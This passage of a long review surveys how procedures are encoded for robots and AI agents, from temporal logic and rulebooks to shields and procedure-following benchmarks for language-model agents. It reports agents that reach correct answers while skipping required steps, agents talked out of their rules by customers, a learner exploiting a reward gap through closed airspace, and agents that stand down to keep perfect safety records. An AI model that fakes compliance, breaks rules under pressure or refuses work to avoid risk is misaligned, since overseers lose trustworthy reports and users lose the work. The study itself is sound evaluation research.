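Unlike the rules, the plan shows who does what and which larger task each step belongs to, so a robot that can't get through one door can look for another way to search the wing. But the plan handles interruptions badly. The response to the alarm doesn't belong to any one step, so the designer has to attach it to all of them or keep it as a separate rule.

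Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic. In the formula below, G means "at all times", F means "now or later", and F with a number means "within that many minutes". The other symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then). Leaving out the room reports, the robot's part of the card becomes:

G ¬left ∧ G(blocked → F≤1 told) ∧ G(alarm → F≤2 out) ∧ F(searched ∨ alarm)

In words, the robot never enters the left wing. Whenever it finds the way blocked, the firefighter knows within a minute. Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is out within two minutes. At some point, the robot has searched the whole right wing or the alarm has sounded.

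The formula specifies the required results and leaves the robot free to choose the steps. A program can check a plan against the formula and, given a good enough model of the building, prove that the plan satisfies it in every situation the model includes. Writing the formula also exposes gaps in the card. For example, the card sets no time limits, so the robot would comply no matter how late it left the building.

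The formula has a loophole, because the robot can satisfy every part of it by standing in the hall until the alarm sounds and then walking out. Whoever wrote the card didn't think to forbid this because no firefighter would do it. The formula can only be true or false, so a robot that misses one cupboard fails just as it would if it missed the whole wing. Few firefighters could also read the formula well enough to spot a mistake.

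These forms work best together, with a plan to divide the work, rules to handle interruptions and formulas to set limits. For all of them, someone still has to connect words like "searched" and "blocked" to what the robot's sensors can measure.

### Eight thousand rules for a simulated pilot

TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft, shows that hand-written rules can cover a wide range of missions. Its developers began work in 1992 and built it on Soar, a software framework for modelling human thinking. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In a 1997 training exercise it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

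The next year, TacAir-Soar made over 200 flights in a five-day exercise, many of them in groups that included human pilots in simulators, as Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*. One pilot who had lost sight of the flight leader joined up with one of the program's aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance. The developers offer this as evidence that the program was hard to tell from a person, but it is a single case, and an aircraft seen from outside gives few clues about who is flying it.

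The developers linked the rules to the doctrine, other documents and expert interviews they were based on. Anyone who questioned what an aircraft did could trace the behaviour to its source and see whether the rule or the doctrine was at fault, which nobody can do with a trained neural network.

The program was also easy to work with because it followed the same procedures as its partners. In a demonstration later in 1998, it flew as wingman to a series of human pilots who gave it spoken orders. Each pilot needed about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. Military pilots already use standard short phrases on the radio, so the program did not have to understand everything a person might say.

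The first of these pilots was careless with the vocabulary, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot ordered it to turn, it answered "Roger", asked for an authentication code and kept flying in the same direction. Once the pilot gave the code, it obeyed immediately and rejoined. The program had correctly followed its procedures, which required it to verify unknown orders by asking for a code. A human wingman might have recognised the leader's voice and turned immediately, although procedures like this exist partly because voices can be misleading.

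All this took more than 7,500 rules according to *Self-Aware Synthetic Forces* (Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel), and about 8,000 according to *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models* (Nielsen, Beard and Lisse, 2003). The 2003 paper names re-engineering after failures as one of the largest costs of developing such programs. It traces the failures to knowledge that is wrong, missing, out of date, contradictory or too vague to use. Even the five robot rules above contradict each other once the alarm sounds, and they include no instruction for what to do after reporting a blockage. Checking 8,000 rules for such problems is far harder, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of rules.

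Beard and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to a lack of common sense. The rules told an aircraft what to do but not what to expect, so it could keep failing without detecting that something was wrong. Their example is an aircraft that has to circle a point in a long oval. They added simple checks, such as whether the aircraft was getting closer to the point it was heading for and whether it was taking too long. If a check failed, the program tried a remedy, such as turning towards the point or giving up the goal. A check of this kind would also rescue the search robot from its blocked corridor, since it would detect that the robot was no nearer to the room after a minute.

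Ideally, experts would write the rules themselves, but they find it hard. Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, reports that in one evaluation each expert entered only about five to seven rules. Russ proposed that a program should learn the rules from examples, which experts can describe more easily than rules. Language models may now do much of the writing, and the Soar project's publication list includes a 2025 method for turning ordinary language into Soar rules. That would make rules easier to write, but somebody would still have to find out how thousands of them behave together.

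### Plays as a shared language

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people should direct machines the way a captain directs a sports team, by calling the name of a play that every player has learned and adding a detail or two. They argue that delegation requires the supervisor and the machines to share a hierarchical model of the task.

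The fire commander could then order a "two-wing search, robot right" and leave everything else to the pair. If the commander knows that somebody sleeps in the end room, the order could be "two-wing search, robot right, end room first". The commander goes one level further down the plan for that detail only. The robot's authority on the ten-level scale described at the start can change from one order to the next, and even between parts of the same order.

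A play also lets the rest of the team know what to expect. A firefighter who hears the order knows the robot's whole task as well as its first move. This works only if the play's name means the same thing to everyone, so a crew needs to practise with the robot's version of each play.

Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions and illustrated it with a scenario. They conclude that delegation can improve performance while keeping the supervisor's workload manageable. Researchers have since found in experiments that plays help in the situations they were designed for. Delegation is harder when no play fits the job, or when one fits only roughly. A commander used to calling plays may choose the nearest one without noticing that it is wrong, or may be out of practice at giving step-by-step orders.

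### What happens when rules conflict?

The simplest way to resolve the conflict between searching and leaving is to rank the rules. If "leave when the alarm sounds" outranks "search every room", the robot leaves.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. The score for a speed limit, for example, can be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit multiplied by how far above it the car goes, so a car that has to speed will do so as little as possible. The score for hitting a person is based on the energy of the impact, so a car that can't avoid a collision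 will still brake.

Under a complete ranking, the car chooses between two outcomes by comparing their scores on the top rule. It picks the outcome with the lower score, or moves on to the next rule if they tie. Suppose an object appears in the lane too close for the car to stop, and the only way round it crosses a double line. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing it.

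The order of the rules needs care, as one of their simulations shows. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. It was bound to hit one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would not. Now the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Some people would defend putting fault ahead of impact speed, but a designer could easily do so without realising.

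Censi and colleagues don't think engineers should make such choices alone. They want national or international regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public discussion, and to leave the details to manufacturers. A rulebook can therefore leave two rules unranked. Someone can later rank them, or add new rules below the existing ones, without reversing any preference the rulebook has already settled. Fire services could then share a national rulebook that each station extends with local rules.

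A strict ranking can also be too rigid, because no gain on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If "finish quickly" ranks below "report each room in full", the robot will spend ten minutes perfecting a report. Designers can avoid this by defining when the higher rule is satisfied. Every report that covers the required items then scores zero, so the robot chooses among them by speed. Designers can also give two rules the same rank and add their weighted scores, but someone must then choose the weights.

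The cars used about 15 rules when the paper appeared. The researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. This count isn't directly comparable to TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules, because a rulebook only ranks outcomes, and a separate planning program has to work out how to drive.

### How far is a "safe distance"?

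Written procedures often use terms like "safe", "prompt" and "if practicable", which people interpret without much thought, but a machine needs a test it can apply. In one of the nuTonomy rulebooks, passing too close to an obstacle means passing closer than a fixed threshold. The violation score is the shortfall, so with a threshold of one metre, a car that passes at 70 centimetres scores 30 centimetres.

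Any fixed number will be wrong in some situations. If the card requires the robot to keep a safe distance from its partner and the designer sets this at two metres, the robot can't pass the firefighter in a narrow corridor, even at a crawl. A better rule uses the robot's stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking. With a reaction time of a quarter of a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.5 metres to stop, while one moving at half a metre per second needs only about 20 centimetres. If the floor is wet and the braking falls by half, the faster robot needs 2.5 metres, so the rule also depends on the robot's estimate of how slippery the floor is.

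Even this covers only collisions. A firefighter may also mean that the robot shouldn't stand between a person and the way out, or come up silently behind someone in smoke. Each needs its own rule, and whoever writes the card may not think of it until something goes wrong.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning thresholds like the clearance distance from data, which lets a car adapt to local driving habits. However, the learned distance is the one people usually keep, which may not be safe. They therefore propose ranking fixed safety rules above the learned ones, so that the learned rules can never override them. This works if the fixed rules are precise and complete, which still requires someone to define "safe".

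### Shields for agents that learn

An agent that learns by trial and error has no written steps to inspect, so designers put limits around it. One method is shielding, in which a separate program, the shield, checks each action before the agent takes it. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shield replaces any action that would violate a safety specification. The specification can be a temporal-logic formula like the one above.

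The shield has to check further ahead than the next step. Suppose the robot must leave the building with at least 10% of its battery, and moving one room in either direction uses 3%. It is six rooms in and has 31% left. Going in one more room would leave it with 28%, which breaks no rule yet, but the way out would then use 21% and leave only 7%. The shield therefore has to block the move now. In general, a shield computes the situations from which the agent can still avoid breaking the formula, and keeps the agent within them.

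A shield can fail if its model of the world is wrong. If rubble doubles the energy needed to get back, the robot in this example will run out of power. A shield also can't enforce a requirement that something happen eventually, such as "search the whole wing", because at any moment the robot could still do it later. Adding a deadline solves that, but some deadlines will be impossible to meet.

Shields can also confuse a human partner, who sees the robot stop but can't see the limit that caused it. The robot should therefore tell its partner when a limit has changed its plan, at least if the change affects the partner.

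### A learning agent in a real jet

The X-62A, an experimental jet based on the F-16, is a striking example of the use of outside limits. In 2023 the US Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA flew it with machine-learning agents in practice dogfights against piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, explains that aviation had ruled out machine learning in such roles because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, independently of the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

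The team also widened the limits gradually. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and only later flew head-on at their opponents. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet, whereas the AlphaDogfight winner sometimes passed its opponents at 100 feet in simulation.

The record is encouraging, but it comes from the Air Force's own announcement, and the team made only 21 test flights. Even if every one had included a dogfight, pilots could still need to step in on as many as 13% of flights, because an agent with that rate would complete 21 flights without intervention about one time in 20.

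A safety pilot also has very little time to react. Kohler puts the speed of the closest encounters at 1,200 miles per hour. If the aircraft were closing at that speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. A person with a switch can deal with an agent that is gradually going wrong, but a machine has to enforce a limit that must hold within a second.

### Three meanings of "constraint"

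Constrained reinforcement learning limits how often the agent breaks a rule, whereas a shield rules out particular actions. For example, the designer might allow violations in at most 5% of missions. In a common version, the training program penalises violations, raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent is within it. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how large a penalty would be enough.

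But "at most 5%" can mean different things. Bagci and colleagues developed CONCORD, a system that proposes plans for simulated air missions, and they separate three meanings of "constraint":

- A known limit is one that a program can check in advance, such as whether a planned route crosses closed airspace.
- An average limit applies to the violation rate over all kinds of mission taken together.
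- A per-scenario limit applies to the violation rate in each kind of mission separately.

They explain the difference between the last two with an invented example. A planner meets two situations, A and B, equally often, and has three options in each. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8, and never breaks a limit in A but breaks one 10% of the time in B. Deferring, or not going ahead, earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. The table shows the best choices for each reading of the 5% limit.

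| Reading of the limit | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% in each situation | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |

The planner that keeps to the average breaks a limit in exactly 5% of its missions, but all of these violations happen in B, where the rate is twice what is permitted. A search robot with an average limit could likewise be very safe in houses and dangerous in factories, so a crew outside a factory could not rely on its overall record.

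### How the learners did in the simulator

Bagci and colleagues compared seven learning methods in a commercial wargame simulator. A mission broke a limit if too many crewed aircraft were lost, if one returned with too little fuel, or if one entered closed airspace. Each method trained three times on five scenarios, with 8,000 missions each time. They then tested every trained agent on 200 new versions of each scenario, for a total of 3,000 test missions per method. They also tested four simple non-learning strategies on 1,000 missions each. The table includes two of these four and gives the results for the single plan that each recommended. A mission counts as called off if the aircraft never left or turned back before the main task.

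| Strategy | Missions with a violation | Average reward | Missions called off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 44.2% | 0.686 | 0% |
| Average limit (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.4% | 0.581 | 27% |
| The same, with known limits blocked | 6.8% | 0.570 | 20% |
| Average limit (CPO) | 1.7% | 0.497 | 55% |
| Average limit (FOCOPS) | 0.4% | 0.500 | 47% |
| Per-scenario limit (HardNet-PPO) | 0.5% | 0.574 | 26% |
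| Fixed "doctrinal" rule | 31.3% | 0.488 | 0.4% |
| Always stand down | 0% | 0.340 | 100% |

The seventh method, ASCPO, learned almost nothing and called off 95% of its missions.

Learning did better than the "doctrinal" rule in the table, but the experiment can't show how a well-written set of procedures would have done. The rule is one fixed recipe that goes ahead whatever the circumstances, whereas real procedures include conditions for changing a plan or calling it off. The researchers wrote the rule for an earlier set of scenarios and did not adapt it to these. They also point out that its name does not stand for the doctrine of any real force. The rule broke no limits in one scenario but broke them in 194 of 200 missions in another, which shows that a single recipe can fail when the scenario changes.

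The agent without constraints earned the most reward but broke a limit in almost half its missions. Three quarters of these violations were entries into closed airspace. The reward did not account for closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly better, so the agent used them. This kind of violation is the easiest to prevent, because a program can check the planned route in advance and remove the forbidden choices. Agents using the two methods that did this never entered closed airspace during testing.

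Some of the average-limit learners behaved like the one in the invented example. In one training run, CPO broke limits in 3.4% of missions overall but 17% in one scenario. In one run of PPO-Lagrangian with known limits blocked, the figures were 3.9% and 19.5%. Both agents stayed within their overall limit, and neither broke any limit in the other four scenarios.

The researchers' own method, HardNet-PPO, may choose only from plans that pass a risk check. Five models, trained on all the missions so far, estimate how likely each plan is to break a limit, and a plan passes only if the highest estimate is 5% or lower. During training, the agent may try other plans only while its violation rate in that scenario is below 5%, so after each violation it must stop exploring the scenario for about 20 missions. The researchers call the plans that pass "certified", although the risk models can be wrong.

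HardNet-PPO was the only method that learned to do the job and kept violations within 5% in every scenario, in all three runs and both kinds of test. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS matched it on the recommended plan. But when the researchers drew plans at random from each agent's strategy, as a planning tool might do to offer alternatives, the violation rate rose to 5.8% for PPO-Lagrangian and 2.9% for FOCOPS, compared with 0.6% for HardNet-PPO. A commander who asks such a tool for a second option would therefore be safer with HardNet-PPO. The evidence is limited, though, to three training runs in one simulator, and each mission involved only one decision and no human teammate.

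### The perfect record of an agent that stays at home

An agent that always stood down committed no violations in 1,000 missions, the best safety record in the table. It still earned about half the reward of the unconstrained agent, because the reward includes points for aircraft that survive. An agent under pressure to avoid violations can easily end up doing the same.

Showing that a plan is safe takes many trials. A plan that breaks a limit 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a violation. So even a perfectly safe plan needs at least 59 clean trials before we can say with 95% confidence that it breaks the limit no more than 5% of the time. An agent that abandons a plan after its first few failures never runs that many trials. In the invented example, such an agent would defer in both situations, earn 0.3 and never break a limit.

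This happened in the simulator, where two of the five scenarios had a plan that did the job and broke no limits in 200 test missions. The five constrained methods other than ASCPO each had three training runs in each of these two scenarios. Across those 30 runs, they found such a plan in three and called the mission off in 23. The unconstrained agent found one in three of its six runs, but only after a period in which about two thirds of its training missions in that scenario broke a limit. In its other three runs, it ended up breaking limits in nearly every mission.

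HardNet-PPO could not go through a period like that because each violation stopped it from exploring. Such caution makes sense when training involves real aircraft or firefighters. In a simulator, where violations hurt nobody, it seems better to let the agent fail as often as it needs to and apply the strict limit afterwards. Bagci and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards plans whose risk is still uncertain, which might require fewer failures.

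Counting called-off missions doesn't catch every useless strategy either. In one scenario, HardNet-PPO produced a plan that went ahead in all 200 test missions but achieved none of its objectives. The plan broke no limits, so the risk check gave no grounds for rejecting it.

Bagci and colleagues therefore want tools like theirs to report how often they call off a mission and how much they achieve, alongside the violation rate. They also distinguish cases where no acceptable plan exists from cases where no plan has passed the check yet. If a search robot will not enter the right wing, the commander needs to know which is the reason. More practice in simulation might produce a plan that passes before the next fire, but if no acceptable plan exists, the crew needs a different robot or a different way to search the wing.

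## How well do language-model agents follow written procedures?

A crew with a language-model agent can skip most of the encoding described in the previous section. The crew can paste the search card unchanged into the agent's instructions and add an exception in ordinary words: "When the low-air alarm sounds, leave the building, unless you are leading someone out." A rule-based program would need a new condition for this exception, a sensor test for "leading someone out", and a check of the new condition against all its other rules.

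In exchange, the crew gives up the certainty of a rule-based program, which carries out its rules every time, including bad ones. A language model chooses each action based on its training and everything in its input, including the card, the conversation and tool results. The card makes the right action more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so somebody has to measure how often the agent complies. Most measurements so far come from customer service and office work, where companies already have written rules for their staff.

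### One customer, one order

Much of the later work extends *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent runs the support desk of a shop or an airline. The agent has written rules and software tools that read and change a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, a simulated customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Davis's hidden instructions are to mention both requests together, choose whichever saves more money if only one is possible, and ask how much each would save. The instructions also describe Davis as in debt, sad and very brief.

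A good agent would handle the request roughly like this:

1. It looks up Davis's account and the order.
2. It finds in the rules that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis can't do both.
3. It looks up the prices and works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. It tells Davis both amounts and asks for confirmation of the return.
5. It calls the return tool with the right order, item and credit card.

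When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database exactly matches the one the correct return would produce and that the agent's messages include the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. It can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order.

This check is quick and needs no human judge, but it tests only the result, not how the agent reached it. An agent that returned the bottle without waiting for Davis to confirm would break the rules and still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

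### Succeeding every time

Support desks and search robots get the same requests repeatedly. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has an 81% chance (0.9²) of succeeding in both of two trials, a 66% chance (0.9⁴) in all of four, and a 43% chance (0.9⁸) in all of eight.

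To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for each task is the share of possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes, which is "*c* choose *k*" divided by "*n* choose *k*". For example, if an agent succeeds in seven of eight trials, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 on that task is 50%.

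The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too. Real agents are somewhere in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on the shop tasks. Its pass^8 was about 25%, whereas it would have been 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard. More recently, on CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers assistants in cars, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67% for single trials and 58% for success in all three trials. If the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 30%.

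A crew can work around failures more easily when they keep happening on the same tasks than when they happen at random. If a robot always fails on spiral staircases, the officer can send someone else up them, but if it fails on a random tenth of all staircases, somebody has to check every one.

### Benchmarks built on operating procedures

Two benchmarks with almost the same name use standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that organisations write for routine work. One of them, SOPBench, was first called *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It states each rule in plain language for the agent and in code for a program that checks whether the agent complied. For example, before booking a driving test, the agent must verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. To pass, the agent must never take an action while a rule forbids it, must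 leave the database in the right state, and must make every required check before the action that depends on it. The last condition catches an agent that skips a check and guesses correctly, which the final-state check in τ-bench would miss.

The first version of the benchmark now called SOPBench had 663 tasks in five areas. Li (2025) describes the current version as having over 900 test cases, seven areas and 167 tools. The early scores are now out of date, but most models of early 2025 passed between 30% and 50% of the tasks, though OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of those in healthcare.

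*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, has 2,411 tasks in 12 areas, including aircraft inspection and dangerous goods. Industry experts wrote the procedures, AI models produced the tools and data, and people checked the results. The team deliberately included vague wording, irrelevant detail and tools that look useful but aren't needed. Real procedures have such faults. One Texas clinic's registration instructions require staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it appears twice. Experienced staff may already know, but an agent has to rely on the text.

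In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), two common agent designs had average success rates of 27% and 48%. The 2026 paper mostly covers models from 2025, and their best results ranged from 57% in one area to 100% in another. Newer models did not always do better. For example, with the same agent design, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. An organisation should therefore test a new model on its own procedures before switching.

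For the newest models, the best evidence comes from AutomationBench, a test of office work from the software company Zapier. Agents carry out 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. Automatic checks determine whether the agent achieved its objectives and whether it broke any guardrails, which are business rules it must follow. The main score is the share of objectives completed, but a task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail.

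*Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that every model broke rules in July 2026, at rates from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 48.6%. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon led *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. It completed about 94% of objectives, so it lost around 15 points to broken rules and only about 6 to unfinished work.

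Partial credit makes the agents look more reliable than they are, though. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, but Artificial Analysis found that it met every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. Small models such as Gemma 3 had the fewest violations, an average of 0.00 per task. Every guardrail holds when a task starts, so a model that does almost nothing can't break one, just like the mission planner that always stood down.

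The τ-bench family has also become harder. Its third version, from March 2026 according to Barres, one of the developers, includes banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts the best published results on these 97 tasks at about 25%, and at only about 40% when the agent gets the right documents at the start, so finding the rules is only part of the difficulty. Qwen3.8 Max has since reached 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September, so the newest models may not have been tested on it.

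Small differences between scores mean little because some tests contain mistakes. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that some tasks are still unsolvable after revisions.

### How agents go wrong

An agent can reach the right answer without following the procedure. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four open-weight models on SOP-Bench. One procedure requires the agent to verify a business's details with a series of tools. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from runs that used none of the required tools. Such cases were much less common across all the procedures they analysed, where 2.1% to 4.5% of runs were correct but skipped most of the procedure.

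A search robot could do the same. If 95 of 100 rooms are empty, a robot that reports every room clear without entering will be right 95% of the time but miss everyone who needs rescuing. Its reports would look the same as those of a robot that searched.

Other agents can carry out the steps but choose the wrong branch of the procedure. In *SOP-Maze*, Wang, Tang and colleagues built 397 cases from 23 business procedures. They separated cases with many options at one point from cases with long chains of conditions because the two require different skills. The first kind requires a precise choice, while in the second an early error can make all the later steps wrong. Schabert and Peters cite a 2025 benchmark, AgentIF, in which many failures on conditional instructions came from misjudging the condition rather than carrying out the action badly. The robot following the search card would make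 this error if it knew what to do when the way was blocked but didn't count a jammed door as a blockage.

Agents also give in to people who want an exception. Li and colleagues had simulated customers try to talk the agent out of its rules. Pass rates fell under this pressure and as the rules became more complex, to as low as 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in healthcare. Newer models still have trouble refusing. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on tasks where the agent had to prevent a forbidden change. The model succeeded in all four trials on 75% of these tasks in the airline setting but only 44% in telephone support. Customer pressure may not explain all of these failures.

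Finally, an agent can follow a procedure that doesn't fit the situation. Suppose the card tells the robot to report a blocked corridor to its partner, but the partner has already left the building with low air. A robot that sends the message and waits for an answer has followed the card without achieving anything. Tests rarely cover this. Yao and colleagues designed each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome, which removes real gaps in the rules. The nearest evidence is from CAR-bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three trials on 80% of the basic tasks but only 46% of the tasks that depend on resolving an ambiguity.

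### Clearer text, released one step at a time

The easiest remedy is to write better procedures. Schabert and Peters rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures using the keywords from internet standards (MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option). The keywords alone made almost no difference. But when they also named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and covered unusual cases, the success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%. Some of the gain came from guessing, because the fuller text also made it easier to guess the answer without using the tools. The share of correct answers reached by skipping most of the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

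They then kept the improved text but had a separate program release it one step at a time, and the agent had to report on each step before it received the next. Runs in which the agent skipped the procedure but still answered correctly fell to 0.2–0.3% of the total. The share of runs that used at least half the expected tools rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%.

Using at least half of the expected tools is a generous standard. When Schabert and Peters counted only runs that used every expected tool, two of the stronger models did worse with step-by-step release, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Step-by-step release prevents agents from skipping large parts of a procedure, but it doesn't make a capable agent more thorough.

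Showing agents only the current step also lowered the overall accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. An agent with this limited view can't look ahead to choose a branch or notice that a later step contradicts the current one. The smallest model gained 6.5 percentage points in correct answers backed by the procedure, apparently because it no longer had to keep track of its place.

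This is most serious when the procedure or one of its tools is faulty. In a warehouse task that Schabert and Peters excluded, the barcode checker based its answer on whether the order number was odd or even. Following the procedure faithfully would have produced the wrong result in 41% of cases. The step-by-step records did, however, help them find such faults by showing exactly where a run went wrong.

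### Checkers and compiled procedures

A checker is a separate program that examines the agent's work in progress. It can be ordinary code or a second language model, and can check single actions or the whole procedure. Kang and colleagues compared these options with GPT 5.4 as the agent. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks on which the agent is likely to succeed in all four trials.

| Safeguard | Airline | Shop | Telephone support |
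|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| Code that checks each change (ToolGuard) | 52.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Language model that checks each change (PolicyGuard) | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| Language model that tracks the whole procedure (PolicyGuide) | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide first turns the written rules into a graph of steps and decisions. Each time the customer writes, the checker works out how far the conversation has got in the graph, finds the first unmet requirement and tells the agent what to do next. In its developers' own tests, the average score over the three areas rose from 42% to 62%, and about 70% of the improvement came from telephone support. Over half the requirements there concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two areas. The agent has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result, often without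 changing anything in the database, so a checker that runs only before database changes would often act too late to correct these steps.

Another limit of checking single actions is that it can block a wrong action without helping the agent take the right one. With PolicyGuard, pass^4 rose from 75% to 100% on airline tasks that required a refusal, but stayed at 19% on those where the agent had to make a permitted change.

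Kang and colleagues also tested the graph and the checker separately, on a smaller set of tasks. Giving the agent the graph without a checker reduced pass^4 in the shop from 57.5% to 35%. Adding a checker to the original text left it at 57.5%, and using the graph and checker together raised it to 72.5%. A crew that gives its agent a flowchart without a checker may therefore do worse than one that gives it plain text.

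PolicyGuide does not guarantee compliance, because it blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. If the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. The shields described in the previous section would block every attempt, but they need a rule that a program can test. A sensible division is to put the few hard limits into code and use a language model to check the rest. Someone also has to inspect the graph, because a mistake in it would misdirect every conversation. GPT 5.4 generated PolicyGuide's graphs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

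### Training and ranked instructions

An organisation could instead train the model on its rules. Kang and colleagues point out that this is often impossible with the largest models, because their makers don't release the weights. Training also suits stable rules better than changing ones, because a crew can edit a card in a minute, but an agent trained on the old version may keep following parts of it. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Schabert and Peters compared their methods with training, so we can't tell from their results which works better.

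Model developers do train models to rank instructions by their source, which is one general skill that following procedures depends on. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, put the company's limits first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. Text the model finds in a web page or a tool's output has no authority of its own. In the Davis task, the shop's rules would outrank any plea from Davis for an exception.

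Training models to rank instructions is meant to keep agents from giving in to users or obeying instructions hidden in documents. It does little to prevent skipped steps, since nobody asked the agent to skip them. The benchmarks here compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of the rest of a model's training.

A crew also needs a more detailed ranking of authority than a shop does. If the procedure is in the agent's standing instructions and the commander speaks to it as a user, the agent may give the commander's orders no more weight than a customer's request. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders, who have different responsibilities. The card would have to specify which of them can waive which rule, and the agent would need a way to tell who is speaking.

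### The missing crew

Most of these tests involve one agent, either alone or with a simulated customer. A customer doesn't work by the agent's rules and rarely cares in what order the agent acts. A firefighter who knows the search card plans around the next step, so a robot that searches the rooms in an unexpected order may confuse the firefighter even if it leaves the building in the same final state. In Schabert and Peters's runs with the full text, the smallest model used an average of 20 different tool sequences for each procedure, and a final-state check would not penalise this variation.

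Telephone support is the closest of these tests to teamwork because the simulated customer has their own tools, and the agent has to guide them through part of the job. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real people with simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that the two groups behaved differently. A good score with a simulated partner may not carry over to a real one, as the Arizona drone crews found with their synthetic pilot.

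The benchmarks don't measure whether agents follow existing advice on working in teams. Yurrita and colleagues drew up 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies. They recommend, among other things, that agents share the initiative on interdependent tasks and fit their proactive behaviour to how the team works. Researchers could test whether agents follow such advice by giving the people and the agent the same card, running each mission several times, and pausing occasionally to ask the people what they expect the agent to do next.

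## When should the agent depart from the procedure?

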